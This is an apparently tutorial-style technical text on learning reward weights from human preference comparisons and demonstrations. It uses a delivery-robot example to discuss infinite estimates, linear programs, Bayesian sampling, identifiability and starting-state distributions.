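Software may not warn the user when an estimate is infinite. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 262 basketball games, at a point in the season when the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of theirs. The program estimated the 76ers' strength relative to the San Antonio Spurs as −19.24, with a standard error of 844.97, and gave no warning that the true estimate was minus infinity. A standard test based on those two numbers found no evidence that the 76ers were weaker than the Spurs, who had won 13 of their 17 games.

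More data doesn't always prevent infinite estimates. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) reports them in a related model with about 5.5 million observations and 37 variables. One can test for separation before fitting by solving a linear program: maximise Σ v·zᵢ subject to v·zᵢ ≥ 0 for every answer, with each entry of v between −1 and 1. If the maximum is above zero, the data are separated.

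### Penalties that keep the weights finite

The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. Ridge regularisation adds (λ/2)‖w‖², which is equivalent to assuming in advance that each weight comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√λ. The minimum is then always finite and unique. For the robot's 60 answers, the estimates are:

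| Prior standard deviation | Road | Mud | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.38 | −1.17 | 1.9 |
| 10 | −0.40 | −1.29 | 5.5 |
| 100 | −0.40 | −1.29 | 9.6 |

The answers largely determine the road and mud weights, but they supply little more than a lower limit on the goal weight, which the prior largely determines. If w_goal were below about 1.4, the chance of choosing A all twenty times would be less than 5%. The true value of w_goal is about 4 on the scale of these estimates.

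Kosmidis and Firth study a penalty that doesn't require choosing λ and adds half the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant to the log-likelihood. They prove that the estimates are finite if the feature differences span all k dimensions. With three pairs and three weights, the penalty is equivalent to adding half an answer to each side of every pair. The counts become 16.5 to 4.5, 15.5 to 5.5 and 20.5 to 0.5, which gives weights of −0.37, −1.21 and 3.3. The goal weight is close to the true value here, but the half answer is a convention that isn't based on information about deliveries.

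*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes an older approach that drops observations with fitted probabilities of 0 or 1 and estimates the weights from the rest. For the robot, this would discard every comparison of A with G and leave the goal weight unknown again.

### A linear program for error-free answers

If the answers contain no errors, there is no need for a model of noise. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, look for any reward that satisfies all the answers at once. With linear features, the problem is to find w such that

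w·zᵢ ≥ ε for every answer, and −1 ≤ w_j ≤ 1 for every weight.

The margin ε is a small positive number, 0.01 in the experiments. It rules out w = 0, which would otherwise satisfy every constraint. The bound on w prevents one from meeting any margin just by making the weights larger.

The steps are short:

1. Write one inequality for each answer, and an equality w·zᵢ = 0 for each tie.
2. Add the bounds on the weights.
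3. Give the constraints to a linear programming solver, either with a fixed ε or with an instruction to make ε as large as possible.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this method when a language model supplies the answers, but they limit the sum of the absolute weights rather than each weight. They note that the linear program may have many solutions. They use logistic regression when they simulate noisy people.

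The robot example shows why that matters. Suppose the answers are A over B, F over E and A over G. Adding twice the first inequality to the second gives −3w_mud ≥ 3ε, so ε cannot exceed 1. It reaches 1 when w_road = −1/3, w_mud = −1 and w_goal is anywhere between 2/3 and 1.

The ratio of mud to road is exactly right, but only by luck. Maximizing ε makes the first two margins equal, and they happen to be equal under the true weights. The answers are consistent with any ratio between 1.5 and 6. The goal weight is much too small, since the true value is more than three times the penalty for mud. If the robot could wait at the depot without a penalty, it would never deliver anything with these weights, because even route A would have a negative return.

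Contradictory answers are a more serious problem. In the original data, 16 answers require A to beat B by ε and 4 require the reverse. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so no positive margin is possible. With ε = 0, both margins must be zero, so the road and mud weights must be zero too. A cycle of preferences has the same effect, because if people prefer A to B, B to G and G to A, the three feature differences add up to zero.

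Kim and colleagues handle conflicting answers by letting each answer miss its inequality by up to an allowance s. They suggest starting with a large s and reducing it until the set of solutions becomes trivial or empty. But if s is large enough to admit conflicting answers about routes A and B, the margin between the two can be anything from −s to s, so the set includes weights that favour either route. Keeping only the majority answer for each pair avoids this but treats a majority of 16 out of 20 the same as one of 11 out of 20.

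The linear program has an advantage when people follow some rule other than Bradley-Terry. Kim and colleagues give an example with three actions. A person who makes no errors prefers the third to the second and the second to the first. Error-free answers would make the maximum-likelihood weights infinite, so the learner limits the length of the weight vector. If the data contain over 40 times as many comparisons of the first two actions as of the last two, most of that length goes to separating the first two, and the best fit wrongly ranks the second action above the third. In the linear program, repeating an answer changes nothing, so even one comparison of the last two actions is enough to put the third first.

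In their simulations with ten states and two actions, the linear program's error also fell faster than that of a cautious form of maximum likelihood. However, the simulated people made no mistakes, as the linear program requires.

### Sampling from the posterior

Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution over the weights, such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution over all weight vectors of length 1. It multiplies the prior by the probability of each answer given the weights, then rescales the result to get the posterior distribution. The order of the answers does not affect the posterior. Bıyık and colleagues update it after every answer in their software.

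The posterior has no simple formula, but an algorithm can draw samples from it by the Metropolis-Hastings method:

1. Start from any w and calculate its prior probability times the probability of all the answers.
2. Propose a new vector w′ by adding a little Gaussian noise to w. If the prior requires length 1, rescale w′ to that length.
3. Divide the result for w′ by the result for w.
4. Move to w′ if this ratio is at least 1. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and record w again if the move fails.
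5. Repeat many times, then discard the early samples and keep only every twentieth or so of the rest, because neighbouring samples are similar.

Suppose the chain for the robot's first 40 answers is at (−0.40, −1.29) and proposes (−0.50, −1.20). The log-likelihood falls from −21.26 to −22.48. With a nearly flat prior, the ratio is e^−1.23 = 0.29, so the chain accepts this move 29% of the time.

If the prior allows only weight vectors of length 1, β must be chosen to suit that length. Scaled to length 1, the true weights are (−0.10, −0.29, 0.95), and A scores only 0.29 higher than B. With β = 1, the model predicts that people choose A 57% of the time, but they chose it 80% of the time. A β of about 4 would fit much better.

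### Why storing the feature sums makes sampling fast

Sampling is easy, but each step can require a lot of computation. Brown and Niekum sampled rewards from demonstrations, so they had to solve the decision process again for every proposed w. When people compare trajectories instead, the likelihood depends only on the returns of those trajectories.

In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), Brown, Coleman and colleagues used this in a method called Bayesian REX (reward extrapolation), which learned to play Atari games. They first trained a neural network to summarise the game screen in 64 numbers. They then froze the network and used those numbers as features, so they only had to learn the 64 weights of a linear reward.

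The sampler calculates Φ(τ) for each trajectory once and stores it. Let m be the number of trajectories, T their length, N the number of samples, k the length of Φ(τ) and C the computation needed to run the network on one screen. The total computation is then proportional to mTC + mkN, instead of mTNC for a network that changes with every proposal. For 12 trajectories of 1,000 screens and 100,000 samples, the network runs 12,000 times instead of 1.2 billion. With k = 64, each proposal takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications to find all the returns.

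Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from 66 preferences in about five minutes on a laptop without using its graphics processor. They estimate that drawing a single sample with the older method would take more than 10 hours on a powerful graphics card. Most of the time saved comes from not training a new policy for each proposal, and a smaller part comes from storing the feature sums.

Given enough rankings, the faster method, Bayesian REX, was as accurate as the older one. On 100 small grid worlds with four features, Bayesian REX learned from ranked random trajectories, while the older method learned from optimal demonstrations. With two trajectories each, the average value loss was 1.78 for Bayesian REX and 0.04 for the older method. With ten each, both lost about 0.02. On each of five Atari games, policies trained on the average sampled reward outscored the best demonstration. The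 rankings in both experiments were error-free, so neither experiment tested how well Bayesian REX works when people make ranking mistakes.

The samples can also reveal that a policy is bad even when its average predicted return is high. In the game Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing survived for almost 100,000 steps and scored zero. Its average predicted return was 102.5, higher than that of any of the four policies that played the game. But the 5th percentile of its predicted returns was −1,557, while the 5th percentile for each of the other four policies was positive.

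A poorly chosen prior can rule out the true weights. In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues excluded any weights that gave the lowest-ranked trajectory a negative return. For the delivery robot, the lowest-ranked trajectory is G, whose return is five times the road weight, so the same rule would exclude every negative road weight, including the true one.

### The Laplace approximation

If sampling is too slow or unnecessary, a Gaussian can approximate the posterior. Its centre is the most probable w, and its covariance is the inverse Hessian of the loss, including the prior's penalty, at that point. With a nearly flat prior, its centre and standard deviations are close to the maximum-likelihood estimate and its standard errors.

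For the first 40 answers, the margin of A over B is 1.39 with a standard deviation of 0.56, and that of F over E is 1.10 with a standard deviation of 0.52. The approximation therefore gives a 99.3% probability that A is better than B and a 98.3% probability that F is better than E. The two comparisons depend on separate answers, so they are independent, and the probability that both are correct is about 98%.

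The Gaussian approximation works badly for the goal weight. With a prior standard deviation of 10, the most probable value is 5.5 and the approximate standard deviation is 3.9, so the Gaussian gives an 8% chance that the goal weight is negative. Under the exact posterior, the chance is around one in a million, because a robot with no reward for arriving would be very unlikely to win all 20 comparisons. The exact posterior falls steeply below its peak and has a long tail above it, with a mean of about 10.

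### Choosing among the procedures

| | Maximum likelihood | Linear program | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional mistakes | Averages over them | One can exclude the true weights | Averages over them |
| Contradictory answers | Bring the margin closer to zero | Leave no solution, or zero weights | Bring the margin closer to zero |
| Cost | A few Newton steps | One linear program | Thousands of cheap steps |
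| Uncertainty | Standard errors | A range of weights, all treated alike | A full distribution |
| Sign of failure | A huge weight with a huge standard error | No solution, zero weights, or a different answer from each solver | Samples that follow the prior, or chains that disagree |

The linear program can find a positive margin only if the answers are completely separated, and unpenalised maximum likelihood then has no finite solution, so the two methods never both work on the same answers. Both fail on the robot's 60 answers. The linear program fails because people disagree about the first two pairs, and maximum likelihood fails because they agree completely about the third. A prior or penalty is therefore necessary, and running the estimate again with a wider prior is a quick way to find which weights depend on the prior.

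## What the feedback leaves undetermined

A thousand more answers comparing A with B and E with F would make the estimates of the delivery robot's road and mud weights more precise, but would give no evidence about the goal weight, which cancels in both pairs. Learning the goal weight requires a different comparison, such as A with G. No question about behaviour can reveal the scale of the reward, such as whether the person counts it in dollars or cents.

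Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar distinction for rewards inferred from optimal behaviour. They call an ambiguity "representational" if the competing rewards produce the same behaviour in every environment, and "experimental" if behaviour in some other environment would distinguish them. A learner who can choose environments freely needs only a few to remove the experimental kind. Amin and Singh count a constant shift as representational because their processes are endless and discounted, but this classification is wrong for a robot whose trips end.

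### The feasible set

An error-free answer gives the inequality w·z ≥ 0, where z is the feature difference. This restricts the weight vector w to a half-space, the region on one side of a plane through zero. The feasible set is the intersection of these half-spaces. As in the linear program, preferences for A over B and F over E allow any mud penalty between 1.5 and 6 times the road penalty. More varied questions narrow this range. Preferring one extra muddy step to four extra road steps limits the ratio to at most 4, and preferring two extra road steps to one muddy step means it is at least 2. The goal weight can still be any number.

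Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same geometry for policies. The behavioural equivalence class of a policy π is the set of all weights for which π is optimal. Let μ(s, a) be the expected feature sum from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The class then consists of the weights that satisfy

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

for every state s, every optimal action a and every alternative b. Brown and Niekum credit this result to Ng and Russell.

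Suppose the robot's policy takes A from s1 and turns back if it ever finds itself one step along B. This gives two inequalities:

- At s1, the wrong turn wastes two road steps, so −2w_road ≥ 0.
- After the wrong turn, going back means five road steps and the goal, while carrying on means two muddy steps and the goal, so 5w_road − 2w_mud ≥ 0.

The second inequality implies that the mud penalty is at least 2.5 times the road penalty. Adding the two inequalities gives the one for preferring A over B, which only implies a ratio of at least 1.5. The full policy narrows the range of possible weights further because it also specifies what to do after a mistake.

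Demonstrations give inequalities only for the states that the person visits, so some demonstrations restrict the weights more than others. Brown and Niekum show this on a grid of six white and grey cells. One optimal demonstration avoids the grey cell but still allows both colours to have the same weight. Another, which starts in the top right corner, restricts the weights as much as the whole policy does.

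They also state that any weights in the class have zero value loss, unless the weights give every state the same reward. Weights on the edge of the class can also lose value, because another policy ties with π under those weights and a planner may pick the wrong one.

The volume of the feasible set can be a misleading measure of uncertainty. Suppose another route from s1, D, has one road step, one muddy step and the goal. Its return is 6, the same as A's. If the person demonstrates both A and D, the inequalities hold in both directions and give 3w_road = w_mud. The feasible set is now flat, so its volume is zero, although the goal weight is still unknown. Brown and Niekum raise this objection to an earlier teaching algorithm by Cakmak and Lopes, which measured uncertainty by volume and could stop too early.

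### Scale and unseen directions

The scale of w is undetermined but harmless, because multiplying w by a positive number changes neither the sign of any w·z nor the ranking of policies.

A second ambiguity arises when some direction u is orthogonal to every feature difference that people could be shown, meaning that u·z = 0 for all of them. Then

(w + u)·z = w·z + u·z = w·z,

and adding u to the weights changes no answer and no answer's probability. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, prove that unlimited Bradley-Terry answers determine all k weights exactly when the feature differences span all k dimensions. Their model, like the maximum-likelihood procedure, sets β to 1.

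Adding u to w changes the value of a policy π from w·μ(π) to w·μ(π) + u·μ(π). The best policy therefore stays the best if u·μ(π) is the same for every policy the robot could choose.

| Direction u | When comparisons cannot reveal it | u·μ(π) | Effect on the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, −1), if the total number of steps is a fourth feature | Always | 0 | None |
| (0, 0, 1) | All trajectories reach the goal | Probability of arriving | None if the robot has to deliver |
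| (1, 1, 1) | Both trajectories in each pair have the same length | Expected number of steps | Can be severe |

The last row shows the constant shift. The middle row depends on what the robot is allowed to do, because a goal weight that is too low matters if the robot can wait at the depot for free.

### Potential-based shaping

Shaping changes the rewards of individual steps without changing which complete trajectory is best. It gives each state s a number ψ(s), called its potential, which is zero for terminal states. It then adds γψ(s′) − ψ(s) to the reward of each step from s to s′. Over n steps:

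1. The return changes by Σ γᵗ(γψ(sₜ₊₁) − ψ(sₜ)).
2. Each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves γⁿψ(sₙ) − ψ(s₀).
3. The first term is zero if the trajectory ends in a terminal state. If the trajectory never ends and γ is below 1, the term shrinks to zero. The return therefore changes by −ψ(s₀).

Potential-based shaping changes the return of every complete trajectory from the same start state by the same amount, so comparing those trajectories cannot reveal it. Shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged, because this holds from every state. Comparing trajectories from different start states can reveal shaping unless the potential is the same at every start state.

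With linear rewards, shaping creates an ambiguity only if a change in the weights can produce the same change in reward. Suppose the delivery robot can drive each stretch in both directions, and a step has the same feature either way. Shaping must then add the same amount to the reward in both directions, which is possible only if the potential is equal at both ends of the stretch. The potential must therefore be the same at every location before the goal.

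Let that number be −10 and γ be 0.9. Each road or mud step gains −9 + 10 = 1, and the final step gains 10, so the weights (−1, −3, 10) become (0, −2, 20). The discounted returns both rise by exactly 10, from 3.1 to 13.1 for route A and from −10 to 0 for driving along the road forever. Road steps no longer carry a penalty, but a delay lowers the return by as much as before because it now discounts a larger goal reward.

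With γ = 1, the same potential changes only the goal weight (the middle row of the table), and the derivation covers only trajectories that end. If the robot could also wait, with all three features at zero, no weights could add 1 to the reward for a waiting step, so comparisons that include waiting would reveal the change.

### What unlimited comparisons can determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show which changes to a reward cannot be detected even with unlimited data. They allow any reward over transitions and assume a known β and a known discount below 1. They expect that requiring the reward to be linear in features may reduce the ambiguity, but leave this to future work.

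| What people compare | Changes that the answers cannot reveal | Enough for the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of any length, with Bradley-Terry noise | Rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
| Complete trajectories from the starting states, with Bradley-Terry noise | Shaping with equal potential at every start, and rewards of steps that no episode can reach | Yes |
| Lotteries over complete trajectories, without errors | The same, and positive scale | Yes |
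| Segments of any length, without errors | Rewards of impossible steps, positive scale and, in some processes, much more | Not always |

The first row is so favourable because people may compare a single step with an empty segment. At β = 1, a person with the true weights prefers a muddy step to nothing 4.7% of the time, and the log-odds of that choice, −3, equal the step's reward. Real studies rarely include such comparisons, and comparing clips of equal length again leaves a constant shift in the reward undetermined. Skalse and colleagues also stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

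When people compare segments without error, how much of the reward remains undetermined depends on the decision process. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, the first step has a positive reward and every later step has zero. Any positive number produces the same ranking, so people's answers determine only the reward's sign. In another example, one action earns 1 and a second earns 1 + γ, the same discounted total as taking the first action twice. That tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards, leaving only their scale undetermined. Skalse and colleagues give only a partial list of the reward changes that leave error-free rankings of complete trajectories the same.

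### Choices under risk

Error-free rankings of outcomes can leave the best policy undetermined when actions have uncertain results. Knox and colleagues give an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. If the prize is 11, the risky action averages 0.5 and is the better choice. If the prize is 9, it averages −0.5 and the safe action is better, even though the outcomes rank in the same order.

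Suppose the weights for losing, playing safe and winning are either (−10, 0, 11) or (−10, 0, 9). Under both sets, a person who never makes mistakes prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, so their answers about outcomes cannot distinguish the two. Yet the two sets recommend different actions when the person must choose between playing safe and a gamble with even odds, because that choice depends on whether the prize is larger than the loss.

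In principle, noisy answers can show whether the prize is larger than the loss. At β = 0.1, people choose a prize of 11 over the safe outcome 75.0% of the time, and the safe outcome over the loss 73.1% of the time. The log-odds are 1.1 and 1.0, so the prize is larger. But it would take about 4,200 answers to each question for this difference to reach two standard errors.

Asking about the gamble itself is much easier. If someone who makes no errors prefers an even chance of winning or losing to the safe outcome, then 0.5w_win + 0.5w_lose ≥ w_safe, which settles the decision. Lotteries therefore do better than single outcomes in the table. Under the regret model, people effectively answer this question whenever they judge a risky action, because they evaluate the decision rather than its result. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based preferences always determine the set of optimal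 policies, even without noise, but this helps only if people judge by regret.

The problem can also occur when outcomes are certain, as Knox and colleagues show with a second counterexample that uses clips of a fixed length. Suppose people compare only single steps by the delivery robot. They prefer a road step to a muddy one whether the road penalty is 1 or 2. But if the robot must choose between two road steps and one muddy step, it should take the road if the penalty is 1 (−2 against −3) and the mud if it is 2 (−4 against −3). One-step clips also give no evidence about the person's discount factor, since discounting only affects later steps.

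### How quickly each kind of feedback narrows the weights

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* compares four kinds of error-free feedback by how much of the weight space each leaves feasible. The researchers used a small gridworld with two features. They drew between 1 and 20 queries of one kind at random, and repeated the draw 100 times for each number of queries.

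With five queries, demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. A single demonstration left only a thin wedge, because it compares the best action with its alternatives in every state it visits. Comparisons narrowed the region steadily and came close to demonstrations at 15 to 20 queries. Corrections and stops levelled off at much wider regions. A demonstration and a comparison each count as one query, although a demonstration usually takes more effort and skill.

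With unlimited feedback, the order changed to comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and stops. A demonstration shows only which trajectory is best from a given start, while comparisons can also rank the remaining trajectories and those from different starts. For the delivery robot, demonstrations of A and F again leave a ratio between 1.5 and 6. Comparing A with F raises the lower limit to 2, and comparing B with E lowers the upper limit to 3.5. The narrower range doesn't change the policy on this map, but it could on another.

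The paper states as a proposition that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller region of the weight space than unlimited demonstrations, but this is not true of every process. Suppose there is one starting state, s1, and only two possible trajectories, A and B. A demonstration of A and a preference for A over B both give 3w_road − 2w_mud ≥ 0, so they leave the same half of the weight space. The appendix excludes this case by assuming that at least one comparison adds something the demonstrations do not imply, which is almost the same as assuming that the region is strictly smaller.

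Ties cause another problem, because the paper's definition of comparison feedback includes only strict preferences. Suppose the trajectories are A, B and D, and D is as good as A. Demonstrations of A and D give 3w_road = w_mud. Strict comparisons show only that A and D are both better than B, which leaves a range of possible ratios between the two weights. Even with unlimited data, demonstrations narrow the weights more than strict comparisons do. Letting people answer "equally good" would remove this difference.

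### Learning on more than one map

The same paper proves that feedback from one environment can leave an ambiguity that another removes. The proof uses the orthogonal directions from above:

1. Take a feature difference z that is possible in the second environment but is not a weighted sum of those in the first.
2. Let u be the part of z that is orthogonal to all the differences in the first environment, with its sign chosen so that it counts against some correct preference in the second.
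3. Adding any multiple of u to the true weights changes no answer in the first environment, and a large enough multiple reverses that preference in the second.

Suppose the robot learns in a town without mud, where all comparisons are between routes to the goal. The mud weight could then be anything, including −1 instead of −3. On the original map, the weights (−1, −1, 10) would send the robot along B instead of A.

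To see how much the layout matters, the researchers sampled 200 six-cell gridworlds and calculated the feasible set of weights from all optimal demonstrations in each. Some layouts left only a thin wedge and others a much larger region. Comparisons might leave less ambiguity than these regions suggest, because they can also rank suboptimal trajectories.

Demonstrations are also less informative when outcome probabilities change, because an action reveals only the expected reward over its possible outcomes. If winning and losing are equally likely, rewards of 11 for a win and −10 for a loss have the same expected value as rewards of 1 and 0. If the chance of winning falls to 10%, the expected values become −7.9 and 0.1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards can depend on the next state, demonstrations may not constrain an action's expected reward at all once its outcome probabilities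 change.

The multi-environment paper's remedy is an algorithm that chooses maps by coverage. It first lists every distinct inequality that feedback on the training maps could provide. It then repeatedly adds the map that supplies the most uncovered inequalities, and chooses individual pieces of feedback from the selected maps in the same way. The researchers tested it on 50 gridworlds and 50 maps with lava, holding out ten of each and repeating the experiment ten times.

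This is how the simulated teacher described earlier brought the value loss on unseen lava maps close to zero. In the plain gridworlds the loss was exactly zero. In both domains, the same number of queries spread randomly over the maps did worse. The algorithm needed few maps, averaging from 4.3 for demonstrations in the gridworlds to 12.0 for stops in the lava maps. Stops were less reliable than the averages suggest, leaving a mean value loss of 0.188 in the lava maps illustrated in the appendix, compared with 0.000 for each of the other kinds of feedback.

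This is good evidence that variety in the maps matters. But running the algorithm requires knowing which inequalities are correct, so a designer who is still trying to learn the weights cannot use it. The designer can, however, calculate which feature differences each map makes possible.

### A rank check

A designer can look for undetermined directions before asking anyone a question:

1. Write the feature difference of each planned comparison as a row of a matrix Z.
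2. Divide each column by a typical size for that feature, so that the units don't affect the result.
3. Calculate the singular values of Z, which any numerical library can do. The number that are clearly above zero is the rank.
4. If the rank is below k, ask the library for the null space, the directions u with Zu = 0. Undo the scaling by dividing each entry of u by the size used for that feature.
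5. For each u, calculate u·Φ(τ) for the routes the robot will have to choose between. If the values differ between routes from the same start, add a comparison with u·z ≠ 0 or fix a weight from other knowledge.

The delivery robot's features are all step counts, so they need no rescaling:

| Planned comparisons | Rank | Undetermined direction |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, F with E | 2 | (0, 0, 1), the goal weight |
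| A with G, F with B | 2 | (1, 1, 1), the constant shift |
| A with B, F with E, A with G | 3 | None |

The singular values for the last row are 7.0, 1.4 and 0.9. Even at full rank, a singular value close to zero would mean that the feedback barely constrains the reward weights in some direction. Bower and Balzano measure this with the smallest eigenvalue of the average of zzᵀ, which is positive exactly when the rank is full. Their bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to that eigenvalue.

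The check assumes that people consider every feature. In Bower and Balzano's model, people may consider only the features that differ most between two options. If they considered only the largest difference, the choices between A and B and between F and E would both depend only on road steps, and the rank would fall from 2 to 1. In that case, the designer should set the ignored entries of Z to zero before calculating the rank.

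Full rank also doesn't guarantee a usable estimate from a finite number of answers. The last row of the table passes the rank check, but when all 20 people chose A over G, the goal weight had no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. A comparison with a smaller expected margin, such as a long delivery against a short trip without a delivery, would help.

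## How the distribution of starting states matters

A designer who takes comparisons from the delivery robot's ordinary episodes will get few that begin at s2, because only 20% of episodes start there. The initial-state distribution p0 therefore influences what the algorithm learns, as well as how one scores the resulting policy. It matters in three ways:

- it determines which trajectories people are likely to see and compare;
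- it weights the starting states when one averages a policy's returns into a single value;
- it can change between the time people give feedback and the time the robot goes to work.

The way a program forms pairs can make s2 even rarer. Suppose it draws two episodes independently and keeps them only if they share a depot. Then 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of draws produce a pair from s2, and it takes 74 draws to have a 95% chance of getting at least one. If the program draws the depot first and then two trajectories from it, 14 pairs are enough for the same chance.

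A planner that can choose a separate route at each depot doesn't need p0, because A is the best route from s1 and F is the best from s2 whatever the probabilities. But p0 matters if the robot has to follow the same rule at both depots, for example if it has a single switch with one setting that avoids mud (A and E) and another that takes the short route (B and F).

| Policy | Value if s2 has probability 0.2 | Value if s2 has probability 0.8 |
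|---|---|---|
| A and F | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| A and E (avoid mud) | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| B and F (short way) | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| B and E | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Avoiding mud is the better setting when most deliveries start at s1, and taking the short way is better when most start at s2.

### Feedback from one depot, deliveries from another

Suppose the designer asks only about completed deliveries from s1. There are two, A and B, and a preference for A shows only that the penalty for a muddy step is more than 1.5 times the penalty for a road step. The weights (−1, −8, 10) fit that answer. Under these weights the robot still takes A from s1, but from s2 it takes the long detour E, because E has a return of 2 and F has a return of 0. Its true return from s2 is then 2, whereas F would have given 5.

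The average loss is 3 times the probability of starting at s2, so it rises from 0.6 to 2.4 if s2's share of the deliveries rises to 0.8. In a test on the original mix of starting states, the policy would have achieved 90% of the best possible value, but on the new mix it achieves only 54%.

One comparison of F with E corrects the mistake. If the person prefers F, the penalty for a muddy step is less than the penalty for 6 road steps, and the robot then chooses correctly from both depots at any p0. More comparisons from s1 help less. An error-free preference for B over G rules out the weights (−1, −8, 10), but (−1, −6.5, 10) is consistent with every comparison from s1 and still makes the robot take E.

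The starting states in the questions therefore don't have to match the ones the robot will start from in use. Covering the choices the robot will face is more important. This assumes that a given feature matters to people by the same amount everywhere. If people mind mud more in the streets around s2 and no feature records the difference, the fitted weights can depend on how many questions come from each depot.

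Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, prove that a learner who draws starting states uniformly at random can make the same kind of mistake. In their setting, each start is a prompt to a language model, and people compare two answers to it. The proof constructs an example:

1. There are N prompts and only T questions, with T much smaller than N. For every prompt but one, the better answer's features minus the worse answer's are (1, 0). For the odd prompt, the difference is (−1/2, √3/2).
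2. The true weights are α(1/2, √3/2), so the better answer leads by α/2 on every prompt.
3. The learner probably never draws the odd prompt. If α is large, people probably make no errors either, and the maximum-likelihood weights of length at most α are then (α, 0).
4. These weights pick the better answer for all the ordinary prompts. For the odd one, they give it a margin of −α/2, so the policy picks the worse answer and loses α/2.

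With 1,000 prompts, 50 questions and α = 13.8, this failure happens at least 90% of the time, and the loss on the one odd prompt is 6.9. Das and colleagues score a policy by its worst prompt, which makes the failure look severe, but the average loss over all 1,000 prompts is only 0.007. The theorem is a good reason to worry about rare starts that may become common or that matter a lot when they occur, but it doesn't show that random sampling does badly on average.

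*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) also uses a strict standard. It counts a policy as aligned to within ε only if the policy's value from every state is at most ε below the best possible. With ε = 1, the delivery robot's average loss of 0.6 would look acceptable, but the robot would fail because its loss from s2 is 3.

### Pairs that begin in different places

Routes A and F are each the best delivery from their own depot. A has a return of 6 and F has a return of 5, so at β = 1 the partial return model gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Segment regret measures only the return the robot could have avoided losing, which is zero for both routes, so the regret model gives 50%. The choice of model matters here because the routes start from different depots. It makes no difference for complete deliveries from the same depot.

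Suppose people judge by partial return and choose A 73% of the time, but the algorithm assumes they judge by regret. It then infers that F's regret is 1 higher than A's. Regret cannot be negative, so F cannot be the best route from s2, and the robot takes E. The opposite mistake does less harm here. If people judge by regret and split evenly, an algorithm that assumes partial return infers that 2w_road − w_mud = 0. It treats a muddy step as being as bad as two road steps instead of three, which still gives the right routes on this map.

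Clips cut from the middle of episodes generally begin in different states. Christiano and colleagues accepted this because they did not want to assume that they could reset the system to any chosen state. In a complicated environment, the robot may be unable to reach a randomly generated state. They acknowledged that different starting states make people's answers harder to interpret. Their instructions encouraged people to judge clips by partial return, asking them to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw. They told raters of Atari games to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, for instance whether it had more lives left.

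Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that both segments have the same start, so their tests of question wording don't directly apply to mixed pairs. Wording can also have unintended effects. In their grid world with random teleportation, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the reward along the path and where the vehicle ended up. The only significant shift was instead towards the regret model.

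Same-start pairs are a sensible default. They are enough if the robot only has to choose a route from wherever it happens to be, because the planner never compares routes from different depots. Cross-start pairs are useful in two other situations:

- Someone can choose the start, such as a dispatcher who decides which depot will serve a customer. A feature that stays constant throughout an episode, such as whether the customer has paid for priority, may cancel in every same-start pair and still matter to the dispatcher.
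- The robot will move to other maps, where a more precise ratio between the weights could change its route. As the previous section showed, a preference for A over F raises the lower limit on the cost of mud from 1.5 to 2 road steps.

When the two segments in a pair start in different states, the person comparing them needs to know which judgement to make. They could be told to judge what happened, even if the robot had no better option (partial return), or how well the robot did given where it began (regret).

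### Comparing whole policies

A person can also compare two policies, each of which produces a mix of trajectories. A preference for π₁ over π₂ means that w·(μ(π₁) − μ(π₂)) ≥ 0, and both feature expectations depend on p0. Under the true weights, a person prefers to avoid mud if s2 has starting probability 0.2, but prefers the short way if it has probability 0.8. Suppose they imagine a probability of 0.8 and choose the short way, while the algorithm uses 0.2. The resulting constraint, −3.6w_road + 1.8w_mud ≥ 0, wrongly implies that a muddy step is at most twice as bad as a road step. The question should therefore state the probability of each starting state.

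In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) explain why one might ask people about policies rather than single trajectories. If one policy produces good and bad trajectories at random and another always produces mediocre ones, comparing single trajectories doesn't show which policy a person prefers.

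In their model, the person reports a preference if the two values differ by more than ε, and otherwise calls the policies indistinguishable. The method also needs a "do nothing" policy with a value of zero:

1. For each feature, compute the policy that collects the most of it. Ask the person to compare these policies, and keep the best as a benchmark.
2. Add policies whose feature expectations point in new directions, until together they span everything that policies can achieve. This step needs no questions.
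3. Estimate the value of each added policy as a fraction of the benchmark's. Following the benchmark with probability α and doing nothing otherwise is worth α times the benchmark. A binary search finds an α at which the person cannot tell this mixture from the added policy. If the added policy is the better one, mix it with doing nothing instead.
4. Each fraction gives a linear equation in w. Solve the equations for the weights, up to scale.

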